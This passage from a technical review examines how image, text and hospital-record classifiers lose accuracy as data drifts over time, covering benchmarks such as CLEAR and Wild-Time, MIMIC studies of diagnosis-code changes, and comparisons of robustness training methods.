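On CLEAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher on average over the five periods than in the first of them. On CLEAR-100, the worst period was only 1.3 points below the first. (The new method that Liu, Miller and colleagues propose raised accuracy on both but left it similarly flat.)

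These scores rule out a large further decline, but they don't show whether accuracy dropped immediately at the cut-off, because the comparison doesn't include in-distribution accuracy. *The CLEAR Benchmark* reports that testing on data from the same period as the training data inflates scores, so there is probably some drop.

CLEAR's construction may also have removed some drift. The dataset has about 300 images per class in every period, which rules out label shift. CLIP picked the 0.1% of images in each period that best matched a description, and paid workers then removed mistakes. Images that CLIP did not match closely to the description, such as photos of an unfamiliar new kind of camera, had little chance of entering the dataset.

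The satellite images are at the other extreme, with accuracy more than 22 points lower in the worst year than in the first year after training. Working back from the average gives accuracies of about 72%, 57% and 50% for 2015, 2016 and 2017. Drift may not be the only cause of the fall after 2015. The images from 2013 to 2015 come from the WILDS validation set, which shares no sites with the other sets but can include the same site in several years. The training period ended in 2014, so a network could have trained on earlier images of the sites used to test it in 2015, but not of those used in 2016 and 2017.

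### Rates of decline on text

Much of what researchers know about how quickly text models become outdated comes from two 2021 studies. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested language models, which predict the next word instead of a class. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. One model trained on text up to September 2017, and a control model trained on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted other documents from those two years.

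| Text | Control | Trained on the past | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

Because both models predicted the same documents, harder documents cannot explain the difference between them. The difference grew over the two years in all three collections. The increases are less comparable across collections because 35% of the control's training text in the larger news collection came from the test years, compared with 6% for WMT.

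The losses were greatest for names and numbers, and grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. For words that were new or had recently become much more common, such as "Novichok", the outdated WMT model had a perplexity of about 110, five times its overall figure. A model with 60% more parameters did better than the smaller outdated model in every month but got worse at about the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller control model had overtaken it.

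A worse language model is not necessarily worse at every task. Lazaridou and colleagues tested models on naming government officials in 2019, and accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older. But when an article supplied with the question contained the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as one trained on text from that year. That comparison covered a gap of only one year. A classifier is likely to lose accuracy slowly if its input contains all the information it needs, and faster if the task requires knowledge of who or what the names refer to.

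Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured seven text classification tasks and one summarization task. They trained GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, on labeled examples from a single period, keeping the amount of data the same for each period within a task. They then held the test period fixed and varied the training period. If S(t′, t) is the score on period t after training on period t′, the quantity they plot is

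D(t′, t) = −(S(t′, t) − S(t, t)) · sign(t′ − t)

If training on data from before or after the test period lowers accuracy, the sign makes D negative for earlier training periods and positive for later ones. The slope of a straight line fitted to D against t′ is then the average loss per year of distance. Luu and colleagues average this slope over the test periods.

Classifiers are scored by macro F1. For each class, this combines the share of the class's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, then averages the results over classes. Classifiers that sorted politicians' tweets by party lost 7.72 points per year of distance from the training period, and those that sorted news articles by publisher lost 5.46. Classifiers that predicted star ratings from food reviews lost only 0.26 points per year, with no clear relation between score and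 distance.

The scores on the latest test period show how much an old training set costs compared with a fresh one.

| Task | Training periods compared | Old data (F1) | Fresh data (F1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 35.8 |
| Party of a politician's tweet | 2015 and 2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–99 and 2010–16 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
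| Conference of an AI paper | 2009–11 and 2018–20 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014 and 2019 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
| Stars of a food review | 2013 and 2019 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

Subject matter alone does not determine how quickly performance falls. Two of the tasks use tweets, but predicting the author's party lost five times as much as recognizing names, because the topics each party tweets about change with the news. Label shift also contributed to the loss on party prediction. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020. Label shift cannot explain the loss on predicting an article's publisher, since Luu and colleagues kept the three publishers equally common in every period.

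Comparing classifiers on the same test period substantially changes the measured loss. The party classifier trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43.0 points. But a classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from 2020, so about 13 points of the fall came from the later tweets being harder and the other 30 from outdated training data. The same correction can be made in a drift matrix by comparing each score with the diagonal score in its column instead of its row. In a cumulative matrix, though, the later network has also trained on more data.

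Updating only the underlying language model helped little. When Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on unlabeled tweets from 2020 before training it on labeled tweets from 2015, its score on 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Training on labeled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. For scientific terms, extra training on abstracts raised the score by more than 9 points, but abstracts from before 2000 helped almost as much as recent ones.

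More recent measurements show that a text classifier can become useless within a year. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, will attract a lot of activity. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks. Random ranking would score 0.5, so its final predictions were no better than chance and possibly worse. It may have deteriorated so much faster than classifiers that predict stars from reviews because the attention a question attracts depends on the forum's users as well as on the question.

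Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated the fixed-test design on web text. For each year in three large collections, they trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters and tested it on text from every year. They calculated each model's excess loss by subtracting the loss of the model trained on the test year. Excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between training and test years in all three collections, and it was larger when models were tested on later years than on earlier ones. A measure like that of Luu and colleagues, which fits one line through both directions, may therefore understate how fast a model gets worse in use.

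Thomas and colleagues also tracked finished models on 12 dated datasets, including the arXiv titles from Wild-Time. On later material, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020. The news results are weak evidence of future accuracy, since those years all came before the models' release and probably before their training data ended. But they show that a fixed model's score can rise or fall because the test material changes.

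Recent scores predicted future scores better, whether scores were rising or falling. Thomas and colleagues used past scores from 19 open models to predict each model's score in the next period. Using only the latest year gave an average error about a third smaller than using the mean of all past years. With monthly scores the improvement was about a fifth, and every forecasting method that modeled the trend or smoothed the series had even smaller errors.

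## Evidence from medical records and systems in use

Portraits and headlines change mainly because the world does, but an institution's records also change, sometimes overnight, when staff adopt new routines, managers buy new software or officials revise a coding system. Most of the evidence in this section comes from MIMIC, a research database of anonymized records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019. Studies that use MIMIC often include the same patients, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies from different hospitals would be.

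Most of these studies report AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. All AUCs below are on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means chance performance.

### A new record system

In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive care software, CareVue, with MetaVision. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and other measurements also got new codes. In a model's raw inputs, the old heart-rate column goes blank and a new one starts to fill, although nothing about the patients has changed.

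The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of each admission. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years under a special agreement for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die there. For each test year from 2003 onwards, they retrained four kinds of model on all earlier years. They compared raw codes with inputs that experts had grouped by meaning, which reduced 181 measurements to 68 clinical concepts. The table gives the largest drop in AUC from the first test year to any later one.

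| Model | Drop with raw codes | Drop with clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 29 | 6 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 22 | 13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network that tracks missing values) | 18 | 7 |
| Logistic regression | 13 | 1 |

Yearly retraining did not prevent the drop, because at first none of the past records used the new codes. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. The successful remedy required experts who knew which codes meant the same thing, and automatic substitutes for them did less well. Statistically compressing the raw inputs gave worse results than using them unchanged, and software that grouped codes by their text descriptions helped only two of the four models.

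A random split would have hidden much of the problem. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUC of 82 on randomly chosen patients but averaged 76 in the year-by-year tests. With clinical concepts, the two figures were 86 and 85.

### Wild-Time's two hospital tasks

Wild-Time takes 270,617 admissions from MIMIC-IV and uses each admission's diagnosis and treatment codes as input. The two tasks are to predict whether the patient died in hospital and whether they were readmitted within 15 days. MIMIC-IV dates each patient only to within a three-year block, so Yao and colleagues trained on the two blocks from 2008 to 2013 and tested on 2014–2016 and 2017–2019.

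| Result | Death in hospital (AUC) | Readmission (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, in-distribution | 90.89 | 73.00 |
| ERM, average of later blocks | 72.89 | 61.33 |
| ERM, worse later block | 65.80 | 59.46 |
| Continual fine-tuning, average of later blocks | 63.37 | 62.19 |
| ERM trained on all periods, average of later blocks | 91.00 | 57.18 |

ERM's 18-point loss on mortality is uncertain because its later AUC had a standard deviation of 9.0 points over three seeds, which gives a conventional 95% interval of about 22 points either way. Stronger evidence of a decline is that all 11 methods lost at least 10.8 points. Continual fine-tuning, which beat ERM by more than 4 points on arXiv titles, lost 26.6 points on mortality with a standard deviation of only 1.9, so emphasizing recent data does not always help.

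Training on all periods lowered accuracy on readmission, although seed noise could account for the difference. Without an improvement, there is no good evidence that drift caused the readmission gap. Later patients may simply be harder to classify.

### Whether new diagnosis codes caused the mortality drop

On October 1, 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes they use in billing. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000, and existing codes changed. The code for HIV, for example, went from 042 to B20.

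Yao and colleagues describe their inputs as ICD-9 codes, but the hospital had stopped assigning those before the 2017–2019 block began. MIMIC's documentation page for *diagnoses_icd* confirms that the database contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. The later inputs can't be blank, because blank inputs would give an AUC of 50, and the network trained on all periods had an AUC of 88.67 even in the worse of the later blocks. They must therefore be ICD-10 codes or ICD-10 codes translated into ICD-9, though Yao and colleagues don't mention any translation.

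Several results are consistent with the codes being new to the network. ERM's AUC was about 80 in 2014–2016, when ICD-9 was in use for 21 of the 36 months, and about 66 in 2017–2019. Fine-tuning's AUC fell from about 74 to 52, which is almost random. New codes could also explain the large spread across seeds. A network stores each code as a list of numbers that starts out random and becomes meaningful only through training, so networks trained with different seeds would respond differently to codes absent from the training data.

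In the experiment with a third of the usual training data, mixup and a related method called LISA both scored exactly 30.29% on readmission in their worse block, with no variation over three seeds. Six networks would be very unlikely to get identical scores unless each gave every patient in that block the same label. If they did, giving every patient the other label would have been 69.7% accurate, about 10 points better than ERM in its worse block with full training data.

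This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Yao and colleagues did not translate the later codes and score the network again. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. They translated MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 codes into ICD-9, divided admissions by date, and predicted death in the latest fifth with an AUC of 97.6. This result may not show that translation removes the problem, because MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a different amount. PhysioNet, which distributes the database, cautions that two patients admitted in the same shifted year may have come in different real years, so the "latest" fifth may be a mixture of periods.

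Ramadan and colleagues were investigating a different flaw, which also affects Wild-Time. Staff finalize diagnosis codes only after discharge, so the codes can reveal the outcome. They found that the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors of death. Wild-Time's mortality network could use the same codes, and no hospital could run it in time to help the patient. Part of the 18-point drop may come from the network's failure to recognize the new versions of these codes.

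### Removing the codes

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) directly tested how the codes affect a different task, predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) six hours ahead. They trained models on MIMIC-IV records from 2008 to 2010, using two sets of inputs that each imitate a commercial system. One set, based on a system from the record-software company Epic, includes laboratory results, drugs and nine diagnoses identified by ICD codes. The other, based on a system from Dascena, has only age and six vital signs. The table shows the AUC of a recurrent network.

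| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic set | 72.9 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Epic set without ICD codes | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| Age and vital signs | 72.3 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 |

Removing the codes reduced the network's loss from 20.4 points to 4.5. Logistic regression lost about 8 points with or without them. Yang and colleagues call the code change a major cause of the decline, but that conclusion depends on the kind of model.

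Their setup may also have exaggerated the effect. For five of the nine diagnoses, including diabetes and hypertension, their published list has only ICD-10 codes. If the list is complete, those inputs were zero for every patient until the switch, so the network could not have learned how to use them from the training years. A hospital that mapped both code versions correctly might see a much smaller loss.

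However, mapping does not remove every difference. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) merged the codes of both versions into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then trained a separate mortality model on each year of MIMIC-IV and tested it on all 12 years. Models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch. The years can be off by up to one, but the main conclusions held when they used the original three-year blocks. This is only an association, and any other lasting change in the middle of the decade could have produced it.

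Studies that used other inputs make it less likely that death itself became much harder to predict. Yang and colleagues also predicted death in intensive care from demographics and vital signs, and their recurrent network's AUC rose from 74.5 in 2008–2010 to 77.7 in 2017–2019. Their patients and inputs differ from Wild-Time's, but the hospital and years are the same.

### Changes in medical practice

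Without diagnosis codes, the sepsis network still lost 4.5 points. One possible reason is that the labels depend on what doctors do. Under the definition Yang and colleagues used, sepsis begins around the time staff order both antibiotics and a laboratory sample, provided organ function also worsens. Between the first and last blocks, screening samples for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86%, and staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, which could have happened even if the disease had not changed. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships had changed its mix of patients, which may have altered these sampling routines.

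In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) measured how much lost performance retraining recovers. Using MIMIC-IV data available four hours after admission to intensive care, they predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. They took diagnoses only from before the current admission, which avoids the leak Ramadan and colleagues describe. For every comparison, they trained 20 networks and averaged the results.

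The largest loss was on sepsis, where AUC fell 9.0 points between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019. Extending the training data to 2016 raised AUC in the later period by up to 4.9 points. The updated networks were still up to 7.1 points behind networks trained on 2017–2019 data, although they sometimes matched those networks on death and ventilation. Methods that look for features that are stable over time, or that use unlabeled records from the later period, were not consistently better than ERM trained on the same years.

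Guo and colleagues also converted the sepsis results into errors per 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model triggers an alert whenever it predicts a risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

At this threshold, the outdated network does worse mainly because it raises seven more false alarms, though it also misses one more case. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work each alert creates and how quickly staff start to ignore alerts.

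### Monitoring classifiers in use

All these studies tested models on stored records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. Evidence from working systems is more realistic but harder to interpret. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that Epic's sepsis model, developed on data from 2013 to 2015, did worse than expected at the Michigan Medicine hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and produced many false alerts. The patients came from a different place as well as a later time, so drift may explain only part of the shortfall.

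Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches, is an older example from outside hospitals. Yao and colleagues write that its predictions did remarkably well in 2008 but were double the true incidence in 2013. The cause can't be determined from the size of the error, because the illness, people's search habits and the search engine can all change in five years.

Holding back the newest stored cases for testing is easier than following a system in use. *XChondNet*, a 2026 classifier that diagnoses cartilage tumors from images, was trained on cases from 2017 to 2022 and was right on 86.8% of those from 2023 and 2024. This is useful evidence about the next two years of cases, but it doesn't cover what happens once doctors start to rely on the output.

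Accuracy is hard to measure while a system is in use. Some labels arrive late, because it takes at least 15 days to learn that a patient has not returned within 15 days. Other labels never arrive. If content moderators review only the posts that a classifier flags, they don't count the harmful posts it misses as errors. Predictions can also change the outcome. When an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm in the records, so a useful model can look worse than it is.

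Regular retraining can hide drift by keeping a model's accuracy level. To measure how much retraining helps, a hospital could keep the original model running in the background and compare its accuracy with the updated model's on the same new patients, once their outcomes are known. The cause of drift is harder to identify when codes, routines and patients all change within a few years. Identifying it takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, such as the one in which Yang and colleagues removed the diagnosis codes.

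## Comparisons of general methods for robustness

Researchers can also compare training methods by keeping the data, the network and the cut-off date fixed and varying only how the network learns. In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues compared ERM with 12 alternatives this way. Most of the alternatives come from work on other problems, such as learning a series of tasks or handling images from a new place. Four use the order of the years, three sort the years into groups, and five ignore dates.

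### Training on one year after another

Fine-tuning trains the network on each year of data in order, without returning to earlier years. The network tends to fit the newest examples best because it trained on them last. It may also lose what it learned from older examples, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The other three continual learning methods are designed to prevent this.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss for each new year:

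(loss on the new year) + (λ/2) Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

Here θ*_j is the value of parameter j after the previous years, and F_j estimates how strongly the network's predictions on earlier data depend on that parameter. Important parameters therefore move less. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a penalty of the same form but estimates importance during training from how much changes to each parameter reduced the loss.

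Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) keeps a store of past examples, 1,000 of them in Wild-Time. Let g be the gradient of the loss on new examples and r the gradient on a sample from the store. If g·r is negative, a normal training step would increase the loss on the stored examples. A-GEM then replaces g with

g − (g·r / r·r) r

which no longer conflicts with r.

Yao and colleagues point out that most such methods aim to preserve accuracy on past data, while Wild-Time measures accuracy on future data. What a model learned about hairstyles from 1935 portraits helps it classify portraits from 2005 only if the two sets of portraits have something in common.

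### Sliding windows in place of groups

Three other methods need training data divided into groups, such as hospitals or countries. A stream of dated examples has no natural groups, so Yao and colleagues treat each run of L consecutive years as a group. Sliding this window one year at a time over T years gives T − L + 1 groups. For example, the four HuffPost training years with L = 2 give three groups: 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. L is three for satellite images, four for arXiv titles and five for portraits.

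CORAL, short for correlation alignment, tries to make the network's internal features look alike in every window. For each pair of windows a and b, it adds a penalty proportional to

‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²

where μ is the mean of the features and C their covariance matrix. This can backfire under label shift. If technology headlines become more common, the average features ought to change, and the penalty discourages a real difference.

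Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a network that no single window would want to adjust. In the version that Yao and colleagues used, the objective is

Σ_w [ R_w(f) + λ (d/ds R_w(s·f) at s = 1)² ]

where R_w is the average loss in window w and s is a number that multiplies the network's outputs. A large derivative means that the window could reduce its loss if the network were more confident, or less. Suppose a cue is 95% reliable in one window and 70% in another. The first calls for confident outputs and the second for cautious ones, so a network that relies on the cue pays a penalty. But if company names predict the section equally well in every training window, as in the earlier headline example, IRM has no reason to drop them. Yao and colleagues add that an invariant relation can itself expire, because it may hold only within a certain stretch of years.

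Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the loss in the worst window:

min_θ max_w R_w(θ)

If future data were a mixture of the past windows, its expected loss would be no higher than the worst window's, because an average of several losses can't exceed the largest of them. Drift usually brings something that no mixture of past years contains, and then this bound is no longer guaranteed. Even without anything new, the method may focus on the wrong years, such as the oldest window in this invented example, which is hard because its photographs are blurred.

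| Rule | Error, oldest window (%) | Error, middle window (%) | Error, latest window (%) | Error, later years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 22 | 20 | 20 | 21 |

GroupDRO selects rule B because its highest error in any past window is 22%, compared with 30% for rule A. With equal numbers of examples in each window, ERM selects A. The later photographs are sharp, so B makes nearly twice as many errors on them as A. B would do better only if blurred photographs came back. In Wild-Time, GroupDRO's accuracy in its worst future year was lower than ERM's on all four text and image tasks.

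### Methods that ignore dates

Mixup replaces training examples with blends of two examples and their labels:

x̃ = a·x_i + (1 − a)·x_j and ỹ = a·y_i + (1 − a)·y_j

with a random a between 0 and 1. The intention is to make the network's output change smoothly between examples. LISA, in the form used here, blends only examples with the same label. A mixture of a girl's portrait from 1935 and one from 1965 keeps its label while the hairstyles of both decades blur. For text, LISA blends the network's features, since nobody can average two headlines word by word. LISA can also pair examples from different groups deliberately, but Yao and colleagues paired them without regard to date.

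SimCLR and SwAV are self-supervised, meaning that they begin by learning from images without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and blurring it, and minimizes

−log [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ) ]

Here z and z′ are the features of the two copies, s is their similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over z′ and the other images in the batch. The loss is small when the copies resemble each other more than they resemble the other images. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy. Both methods then train on labels as usual. On the portraits, however, the first 2,700 of the 3,000 updates used no labels, which left 300 for training on the labeled task.

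Stochastic weight averaging trains a network as usual, records its parameters at several points during training, and averages them. The recorded networks tend to lie around the edge of a region of low loss, and their average lies closer to the middle, where small changes in the data may do less harm.

### Future accuracy on the four tasks

The table gives average future accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds in parentheses.

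| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.50 (6.2) | 54.07 (0.3) | 70.42 (1.2) | 45.94 (1.0) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.98 (1.5) | 44.22 (0.6) | 69.59 (0.1) | 50.31 (0.4) |
| EWC | 80.07 (0.2) | 44.02 (0.7) | 69.42 (1.0) | 50.40 (0.1) |
| SI | 78.70 (3.8) | 44.25 (1.0) | 70.46 (0.3) | 50.21 (0.4) |
| A-GEM | 81.04 (1.4) | 44.10 (0.7) | 70.22 (0.5) | 50.30 (0.4) |
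| CORAL | 77.53 (2.2) | 49.43 (0.4) | 70.05 (0.6) | 42.32 (0.6) |
| IRM | 80.46 (3.5) | 45.00 (1.2) | 70.21 (1.1) | 35.75 (0.9) |
| GroupDRO | 77.06 (1.7) | 43.87 (0.6) | 69.53 (0.5) | 39.06 (0.5) |
| Mixup | 76.72 (1.4) | 53.67 (0.5) | 71.18 (1.2) | 45.12 (0.7) |
| LISA | 83.65 (4.6) | 52.33 (0.4) | 69.99 (0.6) | 47.82 (0.5) |
| SimCLR | 78.59 (2.7) | 44.76 (0.2) | – | – |
| SwAV | 78.38 (1.9) | 44.92 (0.8) | – | – |
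| Weight averaging | 84.25 (3.1) | 54.06 (0.2) | 70.98 (0.1) | 44.36 (0.8) |

No method beats ERM on all four tasks, and none beats it on the satellite images. Jeong and colleagues note that studies of other kinds of shift have often found the same.

On Yearbook, weight averaging beats ERM by 4.8 points and LISA beats ERM by 4.2, but the standard errors of those differences are about 4.0 and 4.5 points. These results are weak evidence that either method improves on ERM. On HuffPost, all 11 methods fall within 1.8 points of each other, and mixup's lead over ERM is smaller than its standard error.

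The arXiv gain is much clearer. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.4 points, about seven standard errors. EWC, SI and A-GEM gained almost exactly as much, so the protection against forgetting added nothing measurable. Training in date order, and finishing on the newest titles, seems to have been enough. (Yao and colleagues write that incremental training did worse than invariant learning on every task except Yearbook. Their own arXiv scores contradict this.)

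The large losses on FMoW-Time are equally clear, but a shared shortfall in training seems a more likely cause than the way each method handles drift. Eight of the 12 alternatives scored between 43.9% and 45.0%, even though they include methods as different as fine-tuning, GroupDRO and SimCLR. Their in-distribution accuracy was also about 11 points below ERM's.

### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse classifier

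When Yao and colleagues reduced the amount of satellite training data, the accuracy gap between the two periods shrank, but accuracy fell in both. Among the methods they compared, a smaller gap also came with lower accuracy in both periods.

| Dataset | Method | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-Time | ERM | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| FMoW-Time | LISA | 55.10 | 52.33 | 2.77 |
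| FMoW-Time | IRM | 46.60 | 45.00 | 1.60 |
| arXiv | ERM | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |
| arXiv | Fine-tuning | 51.42 | 50.31 | 1.11 |
| arXiv | IRM | 46.30 | 35.75 | 10.55 |

On the satellite images, ERM has the highest future accuracy of the 13 methods but also the largest gap, so ranking the methods by gap would put it last. IRM has the smallest gap but is 9 points less accurate than ERM on future data.

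A method's effect on future accuracy equals its effect on in-distribution accuracy plus the reduction in the gap. On the satellite images, IRM reduced the gap by 2.4 points but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 11.5, so future accuracy fell by 9.1. On arXiv, fine-tuning lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.4 points but reduced the gap by 6.7, so future accuracy rose by 4.4. The lower accuracy on old titles is worth accepting in a system that will only classify new ones.

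### Windows, networks and amount of data

Yao and colleagues found that the window methods, GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, are sensitive to how the data is divided into windows. Non-overlapping windows raised future accuracy on FMoW-Time from 43.87% to 48.67% for GroupDRO, from 45.00% to 49.67% for IRM, and by half a point for CORAL, but they made all three methods worse on Yearbook and HuffPost. Shortening the windows from three years to two raised IRM's accuracy on FMoW-Time to 48.50%, while shorter windows lowered GroupDRO's accuracy on Yearbook by about 4 points.

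The sampling of training examples may explain some of this. For the window methods, Yao and colleagues drew equally from every window, however few examples it contained. If nine overlapping windows covered 2002 to 2012, equal draws would reduce the last three years' share of the satellite images drawn from about 74% to about 28%. With four separate windows starting in 2002, that share would be about 42%. The overlapping version would therefore train mostly on a small number of old images. This is a guess, because the paper lists only three windows for this dataset, while its formula gives nine.

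None of these variations changes the comparison with ERM. With separate windows, none of the three methods reached ERM's future accuracy across the four text and image tasks. The finding that they did not beat ERM in Wild-Time is reliable, but their ranking relative to one another is much less so.

Fine-tuning ranked the same against ERM when Yao and colleagues changed the backbone. It scored 7.0 to 9.9 points below ERM on the satellite images with three different networks, and 3.5 to 4.5 points above it on arXiv with three language models. LISA's ranking on the satellite images changed with the backbone, from 1.7 points below ERM with DenseNet to 0.3 above with ResNet50.

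The amount of training data mattered more. With a third of the usual data, mixup scored 53.8% on future satellite images and ERM 50.6%, a difference of about nine standard errors. Mixup's blended examples may partly make up for the missing data. On the portraits, the same cut reduced all four incremental methods to roughly the accuracy of guessing, even on the training years, while ERM still reached 77.1% on future years. How hard ERM is to beat therefore depends on the dataset and its size.

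### The 2025 rerun

Liu, Miller and colleagues repeated most of the comparison while testing their own method. They trained on portraits up to 1993 instead of 1970, and on satellite images up to 2014 instead of 2012. For arXiv they stopped a year earlier, at the end of 2015, and for HuffPost they kept the same cut-off. They also trained for far longer, making roughly 8 to 13 times as many passes through the data for ERM.

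They tested two later versions of weight averaging, SWAD and DiWA, instead of the plain version. SWAD averages the parameters from nearly every training step in a period when validation loss is low. DiWA averages the parameters of networks from separate training runs. The table gives average future accuracy in percent.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.46 | 59.76 | 71.50 | 52.38 |
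| Fine-tuning | 94.72 | 53.99 | 71.98 | 52.43 |
| EWC | 95.12 | 54.55 | 71.53 | 52.78 |
| SI | 94.67 | 54.89 | 71.50 | 47.27 |
| A-GEM | 90.96 | 47.61 | 71.16 | 48.91 |
| CORAL | 91.79 | 51.42 | 70.08 | 45.77 |
| IRM | 94.52 | 54.92 | 70.31 | 45.89 |
| Mixup | 91.12 | 57.73 | 71.16 | 52.77 |
| LISA | 92.97 | 55.52 | 70.24 | 52.41 |
| SWAD | 95.00 | 59.96 | 71.59 | 52.96 |
| DiWA | 95.36 | 60.77 | 71.51 | 52.80 |

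IRM beats ERM by 6 points on Yearbook but loses by almost 5 on the satellite images and more than 6 on arXiv. The two losses agree with Wild-Time. The Yearbook win is harder to interpret because every general method in the rerun beat ERM on the portraits, by 2.5 to 6.9 points. Since a dozen unrelated methods all beat it, ERM's score may have been unusually low. ERM's Yearbook scores varied widely between seeds in Wild-Time, but Liu, Miller and colleagues don't report variation between seeds, so we can't check whether that happened here.

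Fine-tuning's advantage over ERM on arXiv, the clearest gain in Wild-Time, was 4.4 points there but only 0.05 points here. One likely reason is that ERM trained for longer here. It went through all its training titles five times, whereas in Wild-Time it had drawn at most 38% of them. The different cut-off may also have contributed. The size of the gain therefore depends on more than the dataset.

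Liu, Miller and colleagues got better results with a related recipe, which is one step in their own method, temporal experts averaging. They trained with ERM on all periods and then fine-tuned on the latest one, using SI's penalty to keep the parameters from moving far. This raised accuracy to 95.42% on Yearbook, 60.49% on the satellite images and 54.57% on arXiv, and left HuffPost almost unchanged at 71.33%. It also avoided the drop in accuracy that plain fine-tuning causes on the satellite images, where the final training year has only about 90 images per class, probably too few to make up for the network partly forgetting earlier years.

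Weight averaging comes closest to a consistent improvement. SWAD and DiWA beat ERM on all four tasks, though by less than a tenth of a point on HuffPost. On the CLEAR photographs, SWAD fell 13 to 17 points behind ERM, while DiWA matched ERM on the smaller set and beat it by 1.5 points on the larger one. Liu, Miller and colleagues observe that freezing a network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, leads to underfitting on data of this kind, which may explain SWAD's losses. DiWA's results are good, but it needs several training runs, and without a reported spread across random seeds, its smaller leads could be due to chance.

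The A-GEM scores deserve little weight because A-GEM's learning rate on the three larger datasets was 20 to 200 times lower than that of the other methods.

Scores from different reruns are not comparable. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports 32.76% for ERM on the satellite images, against 54.07% in Wild-Time and 59.76% here. It also found that using the most recent model beat ERM and the other baselines on all four datasets, which contradicts the satellite-image results of both other studies. ERM can also mean different things. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, which reran five methods with the Wild-Time code, describes ERM as a model trained independently on each year's data. Such a baseline learns from much less data than one trained on all past years, so beating it is a smaller achievement.

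### Choosing settings with past data

Someone has to choose each method's settings, and often the method itself, before any future data exist. Yao and colleagues held out a random 10% of the data from the training years for this, as did Liu, Miller and colleagues. Choosing by accuracy on past data may rule out a method that gives up some of that accuracy to do better on future data.

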